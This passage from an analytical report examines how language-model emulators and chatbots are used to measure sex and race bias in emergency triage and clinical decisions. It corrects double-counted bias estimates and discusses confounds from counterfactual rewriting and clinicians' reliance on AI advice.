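### Training a copy of the triage nurses

An emulator avoids the problem of observation because it learns from decisions nurses made during ordinary work. Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues built one from data on emergency visits to Bordeaux University Hospital between 2016 and 2021 (*A Counterfactual LLM Framework for Detecting Human Biases*, 2025).

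1. They removed visits for sex-specific conditions, such as pregnancy and prostate disease, and patients at the most urgent triage level, many of whom go straight to resuscitation. This left 144,888 visits.
2. They used half of these to train a language model, Mistral NeMo, to predict the level that the nurse had chosen. The model received the patient's age, sex, vital signs and history, the nurse's notes, and details such as how crowded the department was.
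3. A different language model rewrote each record in the other half for a patient of the opposite sex. It changed the recorded sex and words such as "she" and "husband", with instructions to leave the medical content alone.
4. The emulator rated both versions, and the researchers counted how often the level changed and in which direction.

They then repeated the procedure with 76,432 visits to a hospital in Boston.

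The emulator reproduced about two-thirds of the nurses' ratings on the Bordeaux visits it had not seen in training. Its weighted kappa was 0.718. Kappa measures agreement, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, and the weighted version penalizes larger disagreements more heavily. A simple word-count model reached 0.50, while a medical language model more than twice the size of Mistral NeMo did no better than the emulator, at 0.715.

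| | Bordeaux | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the rating changed | 8.4% | 28.2% |
| Net shift toward a less urgent rating for the female version | 1.1 points | 2.2 points |

In Bordeaux, the emulator rated the female version less urgent in just under 5% of pairs and the male version less urgent in just under 4%. In Boston, the figures were about 15% and 13%. Most of the changes therefore cancel out, and the evidence of bias against women is the small gap between the two percentages in each city. The difference between the sexes was largest at level 3, in the middle of the scale.

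### Why the two shifts should be averaged

When the rewriting turned men into women, the Bordeaux ratings moved toward "less urgent" by a net 1.3 percentage points. When it turned women into men, they moved toward "more urgent" by 0.8 points. The sum of these shifts is the 2.1 points reported in the paper's abstract and cited by Young and Matthews in *EQUITRIAGE*.

Adding them counts the same difference twice. Let *s* be the effect of describing a patient as a woman instead of a man, and let *r* be any effect of the editing itself, whichever sex it produces. Counting a move toward "less urgent" as positive:

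men rewritten as women: r + s = 1.3

women rewritten as men: r − s = −0.8

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 2s = 2.1, so *s* is about 1.05 points. The correct summary is an average weighted by the number of patients in each group:

(40,082 × 1.3 + 32,362 × 0.8) / 72,444 = 1.1

The Boston shifts of 2.0 and 2.5 points likewise average 2.2, although adding them gave 4.4. Guerra-Adames and colleagues now state in their methods section that adding the two would double-count the contrast. The average difference in triage level they report supports the smaller figures. It was 0.011 of a level in Bordeaux and 0.022 in Boston, which is what net shifts of 1.1 and 2.2 points would produce if nearly every change were by one level.

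Using the corrected figure of 1.1 points also lowers the estimate of how many extra less-urgent ratings the bias causes for women in France each year, from about 220,000 to about 115,000. Both figures assume that one hospital's emulator can represent every nurse in the country.

The results table that accompanies the 2.1-point figure also appears to mislabel some of the rates of change for Bordeaux. As labeled, these rates imply almost no net difference between women and men, and they produce the reported shifts of 1.3 and 0.8 only if some of the labels are rearranged. The average difference in level suggests that the labels are wrong and the shifts are right, and the Boston rates agree with their shifts as printed. Because the effect is so small, another team should still confirm the result from the original counts.

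### When editing the record changes the rating

To find out whether the bias came from the recorded sex or from the wording of the notes, the researchers changed one at a time. In one test, they removed the sex field and changed only the gendered words in the notes. The ratings moved toward "more urgent" by 10 to 12 points, whether the words were changed from male to female or from female to male. In the other test, they removed the notes and changed only the sex field. The ratings moved toward "less urgent" by 3.8 points in both directions.

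The results don't support Guerra-Adames and colleagues' conclusion that the sex field and the wording influence ratings in opposite ways. If the patient's sex had caused the shifts, changing men to women should have shifted ratings in the opposite direction from changing women to men. A shift that is the same for both changes is an effect of the procedure, the *r* in the equations above. In the test of wording, *r* was about 11 points, and the part that depended on sex was only about 1 point.

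The rewriting may explain part of this result. A language model asked to change "he" to "she" might also tidy a hurried note or spell out an abbreviation, and the emulator might respond to that. Two reviewers checked 750 rewritten records and classed none as failures, but small changes of style could pass such a check. Rewriting can't be the whole explanation, because *r* was only about a quarter of a point in the main test, which used the same rewritten notes, and the test without notes used no rewritten text. The emulator learned from complete records, so it may also respond erratically when part of one is missing.

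An auditor could separate the effect of the patient's sex from the effect of the rewriting by having the language model rewrite each note without changing the sex, then checking whether the ratings change. Auditors of image classifiers need the same control when they use a generative model to redraw a scan.

### Whether the copy can stand in for the nurses

The method measures nurses' bias only if the emulator responds to a patient's sex as nurses do. A kappa of 0.718 doesn't establish this, because overall agreement could be that good whether nurses' bias was 1 percentage point, 3 points or none. No emulator could match nurses perfectly, since they disagree with one another, but this one disagreed with the recorded rating in about a third of cases, while the bias measured with it amounts to about one case in 100.

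The emulator also gives only the most likely level, which can exaggerate or hide a difference, as running a model at temperature 0 can. If nurses rate 52% of men and 48% of women with a certain record as urgent, the emulator will label all of those men urgent and none of those women. Comparing the probabilities it assigns to each level would reduce this problem.

Another assumption is that the bias comes from the nurses' decisions and not from the text Mistral NeMo was first trained on. To check this, the researchers trained a much smaller model only on the Bordeaux records. Averaging its shifts in the same way gives a bias of about 0.7 points, compared with 1.1 for Mistral NeMo. This suggests that most of the bias came from the hospital's data, though the smaller model was a worse copy of the nurses' decisions, with a kappa of 0.634. Both models also rated notes rewritten by the same general-purpose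 language model, so a bias in the rewriting would have affected both.

The hardest assumption to defend is that the record contains what the nurse saw. In an invented example, 55% of the men and 45% of the women with the same record look visibly ill, and the nurses rate patients as urgent if they look ill, regardless of sex. The emulator has only the record, so it learns that men with this record are usually rated urgent and women usually aren't. Changing the sex would change its rating every time, and the auditor would report a large bias in nurses who had none. The risk is greater in the Boston data, because its notes come from summaries written at discharge, not by the triage nurse, although the researchers cut them down to what a triage nurse could have known.

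The record can also hide bias, because the nurse who chose the urgency level usually wrote the notes too. Suppose a nurse doubts a woman's pain, writes that she "claims" to be in agony and rates her as less urgent. Changing the patient to a man in the record leaves the word "claims" in place, so it lowers the AI copy's urgency rating for both versions and the comparison misses the bias.

Such wording does affect language models. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, gave nine recent models cases about sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. In some versions, a patient "still has 10/10 pain", while in others he "is insisting" that his pain is still a 10. The medical facts were identical, but all nine models tended to choose less intensive care when the note expressed doubt, blame or contempt. One such sentence was enough to change decisions, and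 more sentences had a larger effect.

Guerra-Adames and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They note that the records leave out a patient's tone of voice and visible distress, that the emulator may amplify or distort the nurses' biases, and that nobody knows the correct triage level for each patient. They did not retrain the emulator from different random starting points to check whether the result was stable. They call the work a feasibility study, not direct proof of how nurses behave at the bedside.

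The proposed next step is to have clinicians rate original and sex-swapped notes without knowing the patients' real sex. This would mean testing clinicians on written cases again, but the emulator could make the experiment cheaper by showing which complaints to test. The emulator is better suited to that task than to judging a department's nurses. It can't audit a single nurse, because one nurse will not have made the tens of thousands of decisions used to train the Bordeaux emulator.

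### Giving clinicians and models the same cases

To compare human and machine bias directly, both must judge the same patients. In *Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses*, Kim, Cai and colleagues (2023) gave two chatbots, ChatGPT-4 and Bard, 19 published cases that other researchers had tested on clinicians. They varied the patient's race, sex and social status.

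The results differed from case to case. Asked whether to give a clot-dissolving drug, 52% of the clinicians who saw a Black man said yes, compared with 48% of those who saw a White man. Of six patients, one chatbot recommended the drug only for the White man. In a case of severe acne, clinicians recommended isotretinoin more often for men than for women, and both chatbots ranked it first for men but not for women. Isotretinoin causes serious birth defects, so doctors have a clinical reason to be cautious about prescribing it to some women.

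Kim and colleagues saved only each chatbot's first response, so they compared one answer per patient with percentages from dozens or hundreds of clinicians. A chatbot that chose at random, with even odds, whether to recommend the clot-dissolving drug would give the six patients differing answers about 97% of the time, and so would look biased. Both chatbots are also long out of date.

Researchers have more often tested clinicians and models separately and compared the conclusions. The shift that Huang and colleagues found was in the same direction as the one in earlier experiments where doctors read stigmatizing notes. But in Young and Matthews's pain audit, the models did not show the racial gap that studies of clinicians have found. The studies of clinicians include real patients and the barriers they face, while the models answered short written cases, so this result doesn't show that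 the models would treat pain more fairly.

The Boston emulator's 2.2-point shift also can't be compared directly with the 4.4 points that *EQUITRIAGE* found in DeepSeek, so the figures don't show that the model is twice as biased as nurses. The 2.2 points were measured on an AI copy of the nurses' decisions, while *EQUITRIAGE* included an unusually large share of urgent patients and changed their first names as well as their sex. A fair comparison would give nurses and the model the same random sample of cases, with enough nurses to detect a difference of a few points.

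### When clinicians decide with AI advice

In many hospitals, clinicians and software make decisions together, so auditing each separately can miss how they interact. For example, clinicians may follow the software's bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

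The researchers made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong after building trust with ten correct ones, so the figures don't predict how often this happens in practice. But they suggest that a hospital can't rely on its clinicians to correct a biased system. The doctors who reviewed the population-health score that Obermeyer and colleagues audited corrected little of its bias.

Clinicians can also introduce bias that the software doesn't have by questioning its advice more readily for some patients than others. For example, triage software might underrate the urgency of the same share of women and men, but nurses might catch more of the errors about men.

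| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Patients the software underrates | 10% | 10% |
| Share of those errors that nurses correct | 40% | 80% |
| Patients still underrated | 6% | 2% |

An audit of the software would find equal error rates, yet women would be three times as likely to end up rated too low. The opposite can also happen if nurses know the software underrates women and correct for it.

Goh and colleagues tested for such an effect. After answering each question about the filmed patient, the doctors saw advice from GPT-4 and could change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the White man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman, so the gap hardly changed.

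The result is encouraging but narrow. For the first two questions, every doctor saw the same prepared advice whichever patient they had watched. This tested whether doctors use identical advice equally, but not whether biased advice would make their decisions more biased. Fifty doctors are also too few to rule out a moderate change in the gap. When the researchers repeated the case in May 2024, ChatGPT's advice varied, and it sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days instead of sending the patient to the emergency department.

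A fuller test would vary the patient and the advice separately. Some clinicians would see a woman and others would see a man with the same symptoms. Within each group, some would get correct advice and others would get advice that understated how serious the case was. If clinicians rejected the incorrect advice less often for women, the hospital would have found a bias that arises from the software and the clinicians together.
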